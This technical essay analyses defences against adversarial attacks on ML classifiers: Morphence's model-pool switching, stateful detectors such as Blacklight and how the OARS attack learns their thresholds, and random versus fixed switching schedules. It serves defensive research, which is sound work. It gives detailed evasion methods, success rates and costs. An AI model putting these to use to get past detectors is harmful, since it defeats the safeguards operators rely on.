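This affects what Rashid and Such can claim about the value of finding Q. They say an attacker could use the estimate to cap a query attack below Q, or to collect the answers for training substitutes before Q runs out. They did not separately test how much either would raise the evasion rate. For query attacks they had no comparison to make, because their caps were already below Q.

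A cap below Q does not guarantee that an attack finishes before the pool changes. If Q is 1,000 and the current pool has already answered 500 queries, an attack capped at 900 will still be running when the pool is replaced unless it succeeds within the next 500. To avoid this, the attacker also has to know when the last replacement happened.

To train the substitute models for the transfer attack, Rashid and Such collected answers both within the switching budget and beyond it. Across all the versions they tried, the black-box transfer attack averaged an evasion rate of 56% on DREBIN, 50.3% on AndroZoo and 12.9% on SLEIPNIR. The version that checks each sample against the substitutes reached 96.3%, 96.1% and 42.3% against the weakest defence for each dataset.

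On DREBIN and AndroZoo, success generally rose with the number of training queries and then levelled off. Against nearly all the moving defences on AndroZoo, it was above 80% once the attacker had more than about 100 answers. These attackers could stop well short of Q and lose little. On SLEIPNIR, results against Morphence fluctuated more, which Rashid and Such attribute to its changing pools, but some samples still evaded detection after the attacker exceeded the budget. The average evasion rate against Morphence there was only about 1%, so better timing might help an attacker, if timing was the obstacle.

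Q makes almost no difference to the gray-box transfer attack. The attacker prepares everything offline and submits only the finished samples, so a replacement has no series of queries to interrupt. The attack evaded the moving defences at least 55% of the time on DREBIN and mostly more than 80% of the time on AndroZoo, though Morphence resisted it well on SLEIPNIR.

An attacker can also take changes that have already worked and apply them unaltered to new malware. This succeeded less often, averaging 20% on DREBIN, 4.7% on SLEIPNIR and 3.3% on AndroZoo, so most new samples would need their own attack.

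### What the 100% repeat evasion rate means

Rashid and Such resubmitted each successful adversarial example 100 times to see whether the defences stop repeated attacks, as Amich and Eshete hoped Morphence would. Against Morphence, the average success rate was 100% for all three collections and both kinds of attack. Against StratDef, the black-box query attack also averaged 100% on DREBIN, but only about 54% on the other two collections.

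For Morphence, this result follows almost entirely from the design, because 100 repeats use only a tenth of the budget and usually all go to the same pool. The test therefore shows that an attacker can reuse an example freely while the current pool lasts, but not whether the example still works after the pool is replaced.

A rough calculation suggests that the test shows little about that. Suppose Rashid and Such sent all the repeats one after another to a copy that replaced its pool every 1,000 queries. A replacement would then interrupt one example in ten, on average halfway through its 100 repeats. Even if no example survived a replacement, the average repeat evasion rate would still be about 95%.

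The published figure is 100%, which leaves two main possibilities. Either the examples nearly always still worked after the pool was replaced, or the pool didn't change while Rashid and Such were counting. The second seems more likely for the query attacks, which stop as soon as the label changes. Their examples therefore lie very close to the boundary, and a new pool should catch some of them.

### What good timing adds under a fixed schedule

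In computer security generally, an attacker has to study a system before exploiting it. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) describes the hope behind moving target defences, which is that the system will have changed enough to spoil the attack by the time the attacker is ready. If the schedule of changes is fixed, one can calculate how often a change will spoil an attack and how much an attacker gains by avoiding the changes.

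Suppose the defence replaces its pool after exactly Q queries, only the attacker sends queries, and an attack takes c queries. A replacement destroys all the attacker's progress, so the attack succeeds only if all c queries go to the same pool. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule starts when the current pool has already answered u queries, where u is equally likely to be anything from 0 up to Q. The attack finishes in time if u + c ≤ Q, or u ≤ Q − c. When c is no more than Q, the probability of this is

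(Q − c) / Q = 1 − c/Q

An attacker who starts immediately after a replacement has u = 0 and always succeeds if c ≤ Q. The gain from good timing is therefore c/Q. If c > Q, neither attacker can succeed, so timing makes no difference.

With Q at 1,000, the probabilities are as follows.

| Attack cost (c) | Random start | Start just after a replacement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |
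| 150 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A leak of Q therefore matters most for attacks that need slightly fewer than Q queries. The defence stops nine out of ten attacks that need 900 queries, but only if the attacker starts at a random time. It barely affects attacks that need 100 queries, whatever the attacker knows. Most of the successful query attacks in the malware study were similarly short. The number of queries, c, varied from sample to sample, but the success rate 1 − c/Q is linear in c, so the average of c gives the average success rate as long as no attack needs more than Q queries. With an average of 100 to 150 queries, good timing would add at most 10 to 15 percentage points.

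This gain comes from knowing when the last replacement happened, not from knowing Q. An attacker can detect a replacement by watching a set of probes until one changes label, and can then start on time. Without knowing how many queries the current pool has answered, even an attacker who knows that Q is 1,000 has to start at a random time. Knowing Q does help an attacker judge whether an attack can fit within one pool's lifetime. It also lets an attacker who has seen one replacement predict the next, if they can count all the traffic.

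The defender can use the same formula to choose Q. To stop nine in ten randomly timed attacks that need 100 queries, Q would have to be about 111. Amich and colleagues say that Q should ideally be as low as possible, but training time sets a minimum, which was about 7,200 in the earlier example of a pool that took an hour to make. At that value, a 100-query attack started at a random time succeeds 98.6% of the time. Knowing the secret would raise the attacker's success rate by only 1.4 percentage points, because the defence rarely stops such a short attack anyway.

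*Parameterizing moving target defenses* (2016) models this choice for defences that move between computing platforms. It calculates the attacker's success rate with closed formulas and with stochastic Petri nets, which model systems whose events happen at random times. The two methods agreed, and both showed that some settings make the protected system less secure, even if those settings haven't leaked.

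### Attackers who can try again, or who lose nothing

The figures in the table are for a single attempt. Suppose the attacker carries on after a replacement and needs another c queries against the new pool. If c is no more than Q, that second attempt will always succeed, because it begins with a fresh pool. A replacement interrupts the first attempt with probability c/Q and wastes c/2 queries on average, so the expected total is

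c + c²/(2Q)

For c = 900 and Q = 1,000, this is 1,305 queries, compared with 900 for an attacker who starts just after a replacement. For c = 100, it is 105 instead of 100. A persistent attacker who doesn't know the schedule wastes some queries but eventually succeeds.

Waiting for the right moment also uses up queries. If nobody else is using the service, the attacker has to send the queries that trigger the next replacement, Q/2 on average. That is never less than the c²/(2Q) queries that good timing saves. An attacker who wants one adversarial example from an otherwise idle system therefore uses fewer queries by starting at once and carrying on after any replacement. Waiting is worthwhile when a failed attempt has another drawback, such as leaving too few queries under a usage limit to try again. It also takes fewer queries when other customers' queries trigger the replacement and the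 attacker only has to send occasional probes.

The assumption that a replacement destroys all progress is the most doubtful part of the calculation. It suits attacks that use each answer to choose the next change, such as those that trace the boundary between two labels, because what the attacker has learned about the old boundary may be wrong for the new one. Even then, much of the progress may still carry over. Between Morphence's pools, about 79% of adversarial examples carried over for CIFAR10 and 13% for MNIST.

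Suppose a fraction r of interrupted attacks continue unaffected and the rest fail. From a random start, the chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − r)c/Q, for c up to Q. An attack that needs 900 queries succeeds about 22% of the time if r is 0.13, and 81% if r is 0.79. These values of r are only stand-ins, because Amich and Eshete measured finished examples, not half-finished attacks. But they suggest that the schedule protects much less, and is much less worth discovering, when the pools resemble one another.

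Replacing the pool does little to set back the query attacks that Rashid and Such used, whenever it happens in the schedule. The gray-box attacker adds features in an order fixed beforehand and uses the answers only to decide when to stop. If Morphence replaces its pool after 60 queries, the malware sample still has the 60 features the attacker added. Fooling the new pool may take a few more features or a few less, and the new pool may even accept the sample straight away. The black-box attacker's choices are random, so they don't depend on the answers either. Attacks like these can therefore still succeed when they need more than Q queries.

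## What else do a defence's answers reveal?

To learn Morphence's switching budget, an attacker has to keep sending probes until a label changes. The similarity threshold of a stateful defence is easier to find, because each refusal shows that a query fell on the wrong side of it. The labels and scores a service returns can also help an attacker work out what kind of model the operator uses, how they trained it and when they replaced it.

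### How a stateful defence decides what to refuse

A query attack sends many inputs that differ only slightly from one another. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for that pattern instead of judging each input alone. Its detector consists of a feature extractor, a query store, a threshold and an action.

The feature extractor is a neural network that turns each image into a short list of numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it to give an image and a slightly rotated or shifted copy almost the same numbers, so that an attacker cannot disguise a repeated query with a small rotation. The store keeps these lists separately for each account. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below the threshold, the defence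 cancels the account.

They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone sent them all in random order. Anyone who has the training images and the feature extractor can repeat that calculation, so the threshold is only as secret as those two things. They also foresaw that an attacker could learn something from a ban. The operator can wait for a random number of further queries before cancelling the account, which makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query triggered the ban.

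Attackers can get round a separate store for each account by opening more accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore keeps one store for all accounts and refuses suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. It rounds the pixel values into bins 50 units wide, takes overlapping runs of 20 pixels (50 for larger images), and computes a hash of each run. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any value in the run moves to another bin. Blacklight keeps 50 hashes per image and measures the distance between two images as the share of hashes that differ. By default, it refuses a query whose distance from any stored query is below 0.5.

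PIHA, a defence from 2023, also has a shared store and refuses queries, but uses different features. It blurs the image, keeps only the hue, and records how neighbouring blocks of 7 × 7 pixels compare.

### How refusals lead an attacker to the threshold

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* how to use the defence's refusals against it. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), adds to existing query attacks. The "oracle" is the defence, which the attacker can query as often as they like to learn whether two queries are too similar.

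One of the attacks they adapted, called NES, has to work out which way to change an image x. It adds random noise to x several times and watches how the classifier's scores respond:

estimated direction = (1 / σn) · Σ L(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. Each uᵢ is a random noise pattern, σ is the size of the noise, and n is the number of noisy copies. A small σ gives a good estimate, but the copies are then so alike that Blacklight rejects them. OARS finds the smallest σ that avoids rejection.

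For CIFAR-10, the search begins with σ between 0.05 and 0.5. The attacker sends 20 noisy copies with σ at the midpoint. If the defence refuses any of them, σ is too small and the attacker moves to the upper half of the range. If it accepts them all, the attacker tries the lower half. Ten rounds take 200 queries and narrow the range to less than 0.0005. Even after 20 acceptances, the defence may refuse a later query. When it does, OARS draws new noise of the same size and tries again. Feng and colleagues apply the same approach to the length of each step and to how closely the attack locates the boundary between two labels.

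The attacker learns how far apart their queries must be, which is all the attack needs, without learning that the threshold is 0.5 or even which defence is in place. The search assumes only that refusals become rarer as the queries move further apart, which is true by design of a defence that refuses similar queries.

### How much the attacker gains from learning the spacing

Feng and colleagues ran six query attacks against Blacklight on 100 CIFAR-10 images. An attack succeeded if it found an adversarial example within the permitted amount of change, using at most 100,000 queries. The table shows separately what the attacker gains by trying again after a refusal and by also learning the spacing. The last column gives the average number of queries in successful attacks, including queries spent on the search.

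| Attack | Stops at the first refusal | Tries again after a refusal | Also learns the spacing | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Square | 0% | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| HSJA | 0% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 98% | 1,294 |
| SurFree | 0% | 79% | 81% | 145 |
| Boundary | 0% | 7% | 98% | 3,302 |

Learning the spacing accounts for all of the improvement in NES but almost none of the improvement in SurFree, which searches in random directions and doesn't estimate a gradient. SurFree originally scored 0% mostly because the attacker gave up at the first refusal, so a defender who took that score as evidence of security would have been relying on the attacker not to persist.

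A larger test on 1,000 images gave similar results, with NES at 96% and Boundary at 99%. Results were more mixed on ImageNet's bigger photographs, where NES reached 100% with about 10,500 queries, but HSJA and QEBA reached only 50% and Boundary 38%. Still, for every combination of defence and dataset that Feng and colleagues tested, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

They also attacked a stateful malware detector for industrial equipment, which arranges each program's bytes in a grid and compares the grids. HSJA never succeeded when it stopped at the first refusal. Its success rate rose to 35% when it tried again after refusals, and to 100%, with an average of 985 queries, when it also learned the spacing. The attack alters the grid as if it were a picture, and the altered grid may not correspond to a program that still runs, so this is weaker evidence about real malware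 than the image results are about images.

Online services typically charge $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 model, and Blacklight adds less than $1 to the attacker's bill. The largest increase was about $18, for HSJA on ImageNet. Feng and colleagues also spent about 1,000 queries per dataset choosing the starting ranges for the searches, but an attacker has to do this only once.

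### Why changing the threshold does not restore the secret

Changing a leaked threshold does not necessarily stop an attack. Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so that it also refused queries that were further apart. All six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because the search settled on a wider spacing between queries. The change also raised the share of honest images refused from 0.2% to 0.9%.

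Feng and colleagues found no improvement from four other combinations of pixel-run length and bin width, adjusting the threshold each time to keep false alarms at 0.2%. Every attack succeeded at least 80% of the time, and against each combination at least one attack reached 99%. When they replaced Blacklight's features with two widely used image-matching methods, NES still succeeded 99% and 96% of the time. Square still succeeded 95% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA running together, because OARS treats the pair as one defence with one pattern of refusals.

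A new threshold therefore stays secret only until the attacker repeats the search. The 200 queries in the NES search cost 20 to 30 cents at the prices above, so a leak of the setting would save this attacker roughly that much.

The operator might instead change the threshold every hundred queries, before the search can finish. But false alarms limit how strict the threshold can be, and queries far enough apart to pass at the strictest value also pass at all the others. The attacker can use that spacing throughout and ignore the changes. The wider spacing makes the attack less efficient, but the results at 0.7 suggest it would often still work.

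Someone who knows Blacklight's settings can also evade it without any search. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, picked one random pixel in each run-length block of the image and raised or lowered it by exactly one bin width. This puts the pixel in a different bin, so nearly every run that contains it gets a new hash. They combined this change with the Boundary attack and evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings. Blacklight's hashes included a secret random value, called a salt, but it didn't help because the attacker only has to change the hashes, not predict them.

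Lee and colleagues add that an attacker can find the bin width and run length by trial and error. The estimate needn't be perfect. Moving each pixel by half a bin width worked about 65% of the time.

### Many accounts against bans and usage limits

An attacker facing an unfamiliar stateful defence first needs to know whether opening more accounts will help. Feng and colleagues devised a short test for this. The attacker opens account A and sends the same input repeatedly until the defence reacts. If it hasn't reacted after a reasonable number of queries, there is probably no stateful defence. If it has, the attacker opens account B and sends the input once more. A refusal shows that the accounts share a store, and an ordinary answer suggests that each account has its own.

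Against the 2019 detector, the test takes about 50 queries and one account. The detector compares each query with its 50 nearest neighbours, so it cannot recognise an attack until it has about that many queries. An attacker who sees when the ban comes therefore learns roughly how many queries each account can make before detection.

With separate stores, the attacker doesn't need OARS. They can run the ordinary attack and open a new account after each ban, which takes about one account for every 50 queries. Square took 67 queries and two accounts, and SurFree took 146 queries and three accounts. HSJA needed the most, with 1,063 queries and 21 accounts. All six attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time, and these figures include the queries used for the test.

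Chen and colleagues measured the security of their detector by the number of accounts an attack uses up, assuming that each account requires something such as a fee or a valid phone number. This is reasonable, but two or three accounts is a small number, and SurFree appeared only after they had published the detector. Banning accounts sooner would force the attacker to use more of them. According to Feng and colleagues, the original analysis suggests that this would also greatly increase the number of honest customers banned by mistake. A random delay before each ban would make the attacker's estimate less precise, but would also give the attacker extra queries on every account.

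The same arithmetic applies to usage limits. With a limit of 100 queries per account, the NES attack on Blacklight would take 16 accounts. A shared store like Blacklight's prevents the attacker from escaping detection by changing accounts, but it has to be emptied periodically. The Blacklight paper suggests doing this once a day. It calculates that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish even the fastest attack, but OARS removes the need to wait.

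### The trade-off between catching attacks and refusing honest users

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied how far any threshold can separate the two kinds of query. They begin with a toy defence that rounds each value in an input to the nearest whole number and flags a query if it rounds to exactly the same numbers as an earlier one. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β. For an input with a single value, their result is

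detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) · (1 − f)

where f is the false-positive rate and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The expression 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) is the chance that the noise exceeds half a unit, which is enough to push a value at the centre of its bin into another one.

With f at 0.2%, the defence can catch at most 95% of queries when β is 0.25, 68% when β is 0.5, and 38% when β is 1. Raising f to 0.9% increases the limit at β = 0.5 only from 68% to 69%. In this model, the attacker's choice of spacing affects how many queries the defence can catch far more than the defender's tolerance for false alarms does.

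For an input with d values, Hooda and colleagues take the chance that one value crosses into another bin and raise it to the power d. This gives the probability that every value changes bin, although one change is enough to escape an exact match. Their limit is still correct, but for a whole image it is so close to 100% that it rules out almost nothing.

They then extend the argument to defences with a distance threshold. Let δ be the noise, M the average distance between two honest queries, and K_U and K_L the most and the least by which the feature extractor stretches distances. Their second limit is equivalent to

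detection rate ≤ Pr( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − f) )

A stricter threshold catches noisier copies, but one that is too strict also flags honest queries, so the false-positive rate limits how strict it can be. If honest queries are naturally similar, M is small and the defender has less room to tighten the threshold. The formula again favours the defender, because it seriously restricts detection only when the noise is about as large as the typical difference between two unrelated images.

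The measurements are more useful than the formulas. Hooda and colleagues tested the features of Blacklight and PIHA, mostly on samples of a million images. At every noise level, catching more attack queries meant flagging more legitimate ones, and this trade-off got worse as the attack queries got noisier. But the noise also hurt the attacker, because directions estimated from widely spaced queries increased the classifier's loss less than directions estimated from closely spaced ones. A stateful defence can therefore slow an attack down even when the attacker knows how to avoid refusals, which fits the rise from 900 to 1,540 queries for NES.

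False-positive rates also depend on who the honest users are. The 0.2% figure for Blacklight comes from about a million unrelated pictures. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of stills from fixed cameras, where successive images look alike. At its default settings, it flagged all 100 in their CIFAR-10 test and 96 in their ImageNet test. An operator with customers like these would have to loosen the threshold considerably, and an attacker who knows what the service is for can guess that the threshold is loose.

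### Do newer stateful defences survive an attacker who learns the threshold?

Designers have responded to OARS in three ways: by hiding the refusals, by examining whole sequences of queries, and by adding secret randomness.

Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, describe a defence that hides its refusals by answering suspicious queries with the second most likely label, so the attacker cannot be sure whether an answer is genuine. They also modified Blacklight so that it no longer signalled a refusal, and attacked it on CIFAR-10. OARS became much weaker, succeeding 50% of the time with HSJA and 1% with a search attack called BAGS. But an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attack according to how well earlier attempts went, succeeded 78% of the time with HSJA and 98% with BAGS. This attacker used more queries in total, because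 the limit of 5,000 queries applied to each finished attack and left out the training.

The defence that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues designed also learns from experience. The HSJA version of OARS succeeded only 5% of the time when they had trained the defence against OARS, but 50% of the time when they had trained it against a different attack. The protection therefore depends a good deal on whether the defender has anticipated the attack, and a real defender can't choose which attack to face.

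Sequences of queries are harder to disguise than single queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting graph. An attack tends to produce a tree, with clusters of noisy copies around a point that gradually advances, whereas honest queries do not. The paper reports that OARS succeeded 4.08% of the time against this defence, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. *AdvQDet* (2024), which uses a specially tuned version of a large pretrained image model to compare images, reports that OARS never succeeded and that the defence caught each attack within about three queries on average.

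OARS was built to avoid a threshold on pairs of queries, so it does nothing to disguise a tree. The graph result is good evidence that learning a spacing is no longer enough. It is weaker evidence about an adaptive attacker, who would know about the graph and try to break up its shape.

Lee and colleagues' 2026 defence compares queries using secret randomness. It adds a secret salt to the pixel values before rounding them, then randomly rounds some values up. If it finds a run of similar queries, it checks whether the classifier's scores for them are correlated over time, as they tend to be when each query depends on the answer to the previous one. This second check clears most sequences from honest users, including the camera stills.

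OARS failed against the first check in every attempt, with up to 50,000 queries each. But there are three reasons for caution:

- Lee and colleagues used only 20 images per dataset. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).
- Their version of OARS also scored 0% against ordinary Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reached 82% with HSJA and 98% with Boundary. Their attack may simply have been weaker.
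- OARS failed just as completely when they removed the salt and the random rounding. The wider bins, 80 units instead of 50, may explain the result without any secret.

They also tested OARS against the first check alone. The complete defence raises an alarm only if both checks do, so an attacker could try to evade the second instead, perhaps by sending queries in an order that hides the correlation.

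### Recovering training settings and model types

Ordinary answers can expose choices that the operator made long before the first query. In *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (2018), Binghui Wang and Neil Gong showed how to recover a training setting from a finished model. Many models are trained to minimise an error plus a penalty on large weights, and a number μ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear model with inputs X, correct outputs y and weights w, training minimises

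‖y − Xw‖² + μ‖w‖²

At the minimum, a small change in any weight makes no difference, so Xᵀ(y − Xw) = μw. An attacker who has the training data and the weights knows everything in this equation except μ, and can solve for μ. With more than one weight, there are more equations than unknowns, so the attacker takes the value of μ that fits best. An attacker without the weights can first try to extract them through queries.

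The method needs the training data, the training procedure and a model trained close to its minimum, so it suits the gray-box attacker with leaked data better than a complete outsider. It recovers only settings that appear in the training formula, which excludes settings such as Morphence's pool size.

Seong Joon Oh and colleagues needed less inside knowledge in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2018). They trained thousands of digit classifiers with different designs, gave them all the same images, and trained another model to predict each classifier's design from its answers. This model predicted features such as layer type and training method considerably better than chance. They also found that knowing a network's family makes transfer attacks on it more effective, because the attacker can build a better substitute.

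This matters for defences such as MTDeep, which choose among a few networks with different architectures. But Oh and colleagues studied single, unchanging networks. If a defence switches networks on every query, an attacker would have to separate the answers of several networks before identifying any of them.

### Detecting a changed model behind an API

An API is the interface through which programs send queries to a service. Customers of language-model APIs have their own reason to look for model changes, because a provider may replace a model without telling them. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) examines which model an API is serving. *You've Changed* (2025) measures features of the text a model produces, then uses a standard statistical test to judge whether two batches of text came from the same model.

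*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) states the problem formally. Let θ₀ be the model's parameters at the start and θ₁ its parameters later. The null hypothesis H₀ is that they are equal, and H₁ is that they differ. A test φ returns 1 for "changed" and 0 for "unchanged", and a good one makes

Pr(φ = 1 | H₀) + Pr(φ = 0 | H₁)

as small as possible. This is the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a missed change. A test that ignores the answers scores 1, so anything lower means that the answers contain some information about the change.

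Such tests need far fewer tokens (word fragments) when the API reveals probabilities as well as text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. Each test takes 28 tokens of input and 20 of output, about a thousandth of what the method from *Model Equality Testing* uses. It was also more accurate, scoring 0.915 against 0.670 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study monitored 189 API endpoints (separate addresses for models) from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and concluded that undisclosed changes are widespread. Nobody outside the providers knows which of the suspected changes were real, so the study flagged only very large shifts.

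An attacker could use the same tests to check whether a defence has renewed its pool of models. Probabilities can change with every renewal even if each probe keeps its label, so renewals are harder to detect when the operator returns only labels. However, the tests come from work on language models and on services that change occasionally. The log-probability method compares one window of 24 answers with the next. It would be of little use against a defence that switches models on every query, because both windows would contain much the same mixture of models.

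## Does an unpredictable switching schedule limit the damage?

Morphence replaces its pool only in response to queries, so an attacker can count towards the next replacement or bring it forward by sending more queries. After working out Morphence's Q, Rashid and Such advised designers not to let users' behaviour alone decide when a defence moves, and recommended a trigger that doesn't depend on users, such as time or randomness.

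If a defence replaces its pool every hour on the hour, users' queries don't affect the schedule. But the schedule is easier to predict than Morphence's, because the attacker no longer needs to know how much traffic other customers send, and an attacker who sends queries faster still fits more of them into the hour. A random trigger can be unpredictable even if it depends on queries, since an attacker can make replacements more frequent by sending more queries but cannot tell when the next one will come. Rashid and Such did not build a version of Morphence with a timed or random trigger, so the effect has to be calculated.

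### Replacing the pool with the same probability after every query

Suppose the defence replaces its pool with probability p = 1/Q after each query. A pool still answers Q queries on average, but its chance of remaining in use after the next query is always 1 − p, however long it has lasted. This schedule is called memoryless, and seeing the last replacement does not help an attacker who knows Q predict the next one.

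An attack that needs c queries to the same pool succeeds on a single try if none of the c draws triggers a replacement. The probability of this is

(1 − p)^c ≈ e^(−c/Q)

An attacker who starts again after every replacement will succeed eventually. Let E_k be the average number of queries it takes to get k in a row without a replacement. The attacker first has to get k − 1 in a row, then sends one more query, and with probability p has to start from nothing:

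E_k = E_(k−1) + 1 + p · E_k

Starting from E_0 = 0 and solving for each k in turn gives the average total for an attack that needs c queries:

E_c = ((1 − p)^(−c) − 1) / p

The table compares this schedule with a fixed one when Q is 1,000, only the attacker sends queries, and a replacement destroys all progress.

| Attack cost (c) | Fixed schedule, random start | Fixed schedule, start just after a replacement | Memoryless schedule, any start | Memoryless schedule, average total queries |
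|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 90% | 105 |
| 500 | 50% | 100% | 61% | 650 |
| 900 | 10% | 100% | 41% | 1,460 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 0% | 22% | 3,490 |
| 3,000 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 19,100 |

An attacker who knows the fixed schedule can start as soon as a new pool comes into use, so an attack that needs 900 queries always succeeds. The memoryless schedule cuts the chance of success per attempt to 41% and raises the average number of queries needed to succeed from 900 to about 1,460. For an attack that needs 3,000 queries, the memoryless schedule helps the attacker. No pool lasts that long under the fixed schedule, but about one in 20 does under the memoryless one, so an attacker who keeps trying succeeds after about 19,100 queries on average. Against an informed attacker, randomness therefore helps the defender when c is below Q and hurts when c is above it.

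Randomising the schedule weakens the defence in both cases when the attacker doesn't know the timing, because 1 − c/Q is never larger than e^(−c/Q). The fixed schedule stops nine in ten randomly timed attacks that need 900 queries, while the memoryless schedule stops only six in ten. Randomising gives up some of this protection in return for protection against attackers who do know the timing, so it makes sense only if the operator expects the timing to leak.

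An unpredictable switching schedule does little to stop short attacks. The 100- to 150-query attacks typical of the malware study would succeed on the first try 86% to 90% of the time under the memoryless schedule. An attacker who keeps retrying until one succeeds would need about 105 to 162 queries on average.

When other customers also send queries, the attacker gets fewer queries between replacements on average. If the attacker sends half the traffic, the defence makes two draws for each of the attacker's queries. The chance of completing a 900-query attack on one try falls to about 17%, and the average number of queries the attacker must send, including failed tries, rises to about 2,530. Under a fixed schedule with the same traffic, the attacker gets only about 500 queries per pool, so the attack would never succeed.

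### What the attacker can still use

Trying to predict replacements is useless under a memoryless schedule, but noticing them still helps the attacker. The total of 1,460 queries assumes that the attacker notices each replacement immediately and starts again. An attacker who finishes every failed attempt sends 900 queries each time and needs about 2,210 on average. For an attack that needs 3,000 queries, the average total is about 19,100 if the attacker notices replacements immediately and 60,300 if every failed attempt is finished. The probes that reveal a fixed Q are therefore still useful, though they also use up queries.

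An adversarial example keeps working until the pool it fooled is replaced, so the schedule also determines how long an attacker can reuse it. Suppose an attacker begins a new 900-query attack after every replacement and uses the resulting example until the next one. Under the fixed schedule, the attack uses 900 of the queries to each pool and leaves 100, so a working example is available for 10% of all queries. Under the memoryless schedule, a pool that has lasted 900 queries will answer another 1,000 on average. A working example is therefore available for 41% of all queries, which is the share that go to pools that have already answered at least 900.

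So the better schedule depends on what the attacker wants. The memoryless schedule makes it harder to get one malicious file past a detector, but it helps an attacker who wants to keep sending malicious files, because successes last longer.

### Adding a hard upper limit

Long attacks succeed under a memoryless schedule because a few pools last much longer than average. The operator can prevent this by replacing the pool when a random draw triggers it or after 2,000 queries, whichever comes first. An attack that needs 3,000 queries against the same pool then never succeeds, even if the attacker knows the limit.

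The limit makes replacements more frequent. With p still at 1/1,000, a pool lasts about 865 queries on average, so the operator needs about 16% more pools. Lowering p to about 1/1,255 brings the average back to 1,000, but medium-length attacks then succeed more often. A 900-query attack that starts just after a replacement succeeds 49% of the time, compared with 41% without the limit.

With a limit, attackers also benefit again from knowing when the pool was last replaced, because an old pool will soon be replaced. The same 900-query attack succeeds only 36% of the time from a random start, 13 percentage points less often than when it starts just after a replacement. Under a fixed schedule, the difference is 90 points.

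A random schedule is certain to stop an attack only if its limit is below c, the number of queries that attack needs. With a limit of 2,000, a well-timed attack that needs 1,500 queries still succeeds 30% of the time, whereas it would never succeed under a fixed Q of 1,000. Researchers also keep finding attacks that need fewer queries. If an operator can keep the limit below what the most efficient attack needs, a fixed schedule with the same limit would stop that attack too. The random draws therefore help only against attacks that can finish within the limit.

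### FlipIt: fixed and random timing as a game

Cryptographers had already compared regular and random timing for other defences, such as changing passwords. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, describe a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, which could be a password, a cryptographic key or a whole computer system. Either player can take control at any moment by paying a fixed cost. Neither sees the other's moves as they happen, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. Each player's score, or benefit, is

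share of time in control − cost per move × moves per unit of time

Van Dijk and colleagues proved that if neither player learns anything during the game, moving at regular intervals from a random starting time beats every other schedule that has the same average rate and gaps drawn independently from one distribution. This matches the result above, where the ignorant attacker does worse against a fixed Q than against a memoryless schedule.

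The result changes if the attacker, each time they move, learns when the defender last moved. Van Dijk and colleagues consider this realistic because someone with a stolen password can keep trying it to see when it expires, much as an attacker on Morphence can keep sending a probe. If the defender moves at regular intervals, this attacker soon learns the timetable, moves immediately after the defender each time, and controls the resource almost permanently, despite the effort the defender spends on every move.

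The same knowledge is useless against a defender whose gaps between moves follow an exponential distribution, the continuous form of the memoryless schedule. The attacker then does best by moving at regular intervals or not playing at all. When each move subtracts the same amount from either player's benefit, the best exponential schedule gives the defender a benefit of about 0.13 and the attacker 0.54. Random timing prevents the collapse that regular timing causes, but the attacker still does much better than the defender.

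The defender does best by lowering its own cost per move, k₀. If it moves at regular intervals shorter than k₁ units of time, where k₁ is the attacker's cost per move, an informed attacker gives up, because each takeover would be worth less than it costs. This gives the defender a benefit of almost 1 − k₀/k₁. By van Dijk and colleagues' formulas, the best exponential schedule gives exactly 1 − k₀/k₁ whenever k₀ is less than 0.854 times k₁. Below that threshold, exponential timing therefore gains the defender nothing over a fast regular schedule.

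### A fixed wait followed by a random one

Van Dijk and colleagues improved on the exponential schedule by making the defender wait for a fixed time after each move before the random delay begins. In their simulations, this raised the defender's benefit by 15% to 140%. When an attacker's move cost twice as much as a defender's, the benefit rose from 0.5 to 0.72. Their intuitive explanation is that both players move less often and so spend less. They did not prove that this schedule is the best.

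To apply the same idea to a model pool, suppose the defence keeps each new pool for 500 queries, then replaces it with probability 1/500 after each further query. A pool still answers 1,000 queries on average. The table compares this schedule with the others, which have the same average, for attackers who start just after a replacement and notice every later one.

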